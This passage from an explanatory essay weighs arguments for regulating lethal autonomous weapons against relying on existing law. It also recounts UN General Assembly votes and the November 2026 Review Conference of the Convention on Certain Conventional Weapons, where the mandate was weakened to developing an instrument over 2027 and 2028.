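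The best argument for regulation is that a weapon's danger depends on where and how people use it, as it did with the anti-tank dogs. Rules can address this by limiting targets, area and duration, and an officer can check most of these limits before an attack without understanding the weapon's software. The weakness is that general terms such as "limited duration" permit almost anything, while exact figures would have to differ for land, sea and air, and for each kind of weapon.

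Supporters of relying on existing law reply that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. They add that a treaty about one technology may soon be out of date and would restrain only the states that join it. If an autonomous weapon proves more accurate than soldiers, they argue, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Britain held in 2013 that the existing rules were enough, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia made the same argument at the latest UN conference.

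This is persuasive for clear cases, such as releasing a weapon in a town when its user knows it cannot distinguish a bus from a tank. It is much less helpful for other cases, because existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about the area a weapon will search, or how long after release his judgement still counts. Weapons reviews could answer these questions for each weapon, but Britain, for example, does not publish its reviews, so other states cannot learn from them or check them. The animal cases give more support to limits on use than to the other two positions. They cannot settle the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person, which would remain even if the machine made no mistakes.

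### Votes in the General Assembly

Large majorities of the UN General Assembly have supported work on autonomous weapons. Votes in favour rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly passed another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. China, Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained.

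Opposition to UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has grown slightly. In the committee that votes on them first, 3 states voted against in November 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 5 did a year later. The United States supported a separate resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. Its delegation objected that the text might lead towards a global system of governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

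The resolution that received 164 votes asked the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so a vote for it was not a vote for a treaty. At the 2026 conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a single country can block a decision in the weapons convention.

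### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's expert group finished a text in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, since nearly 130 countries had agreed on how to define the weapons. The states then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year.

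About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes final hours spent mostly in dispute over wording. The original proposal was to "negotiate" a legally binding "protocol". By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and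 restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account rests on what delegates told one another in the corridors. But the news agencies also report that the outcome was much weaker than the original proposal.

Under the agreed text, the expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

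Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention, Reuters reports. Governments used such a process in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines, after talks within the convention had produced only restrictions. Most states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. By late 2025, several members were planning to withdraw, as the United Nations noted in its account of that year's votes. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set exact limits without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.
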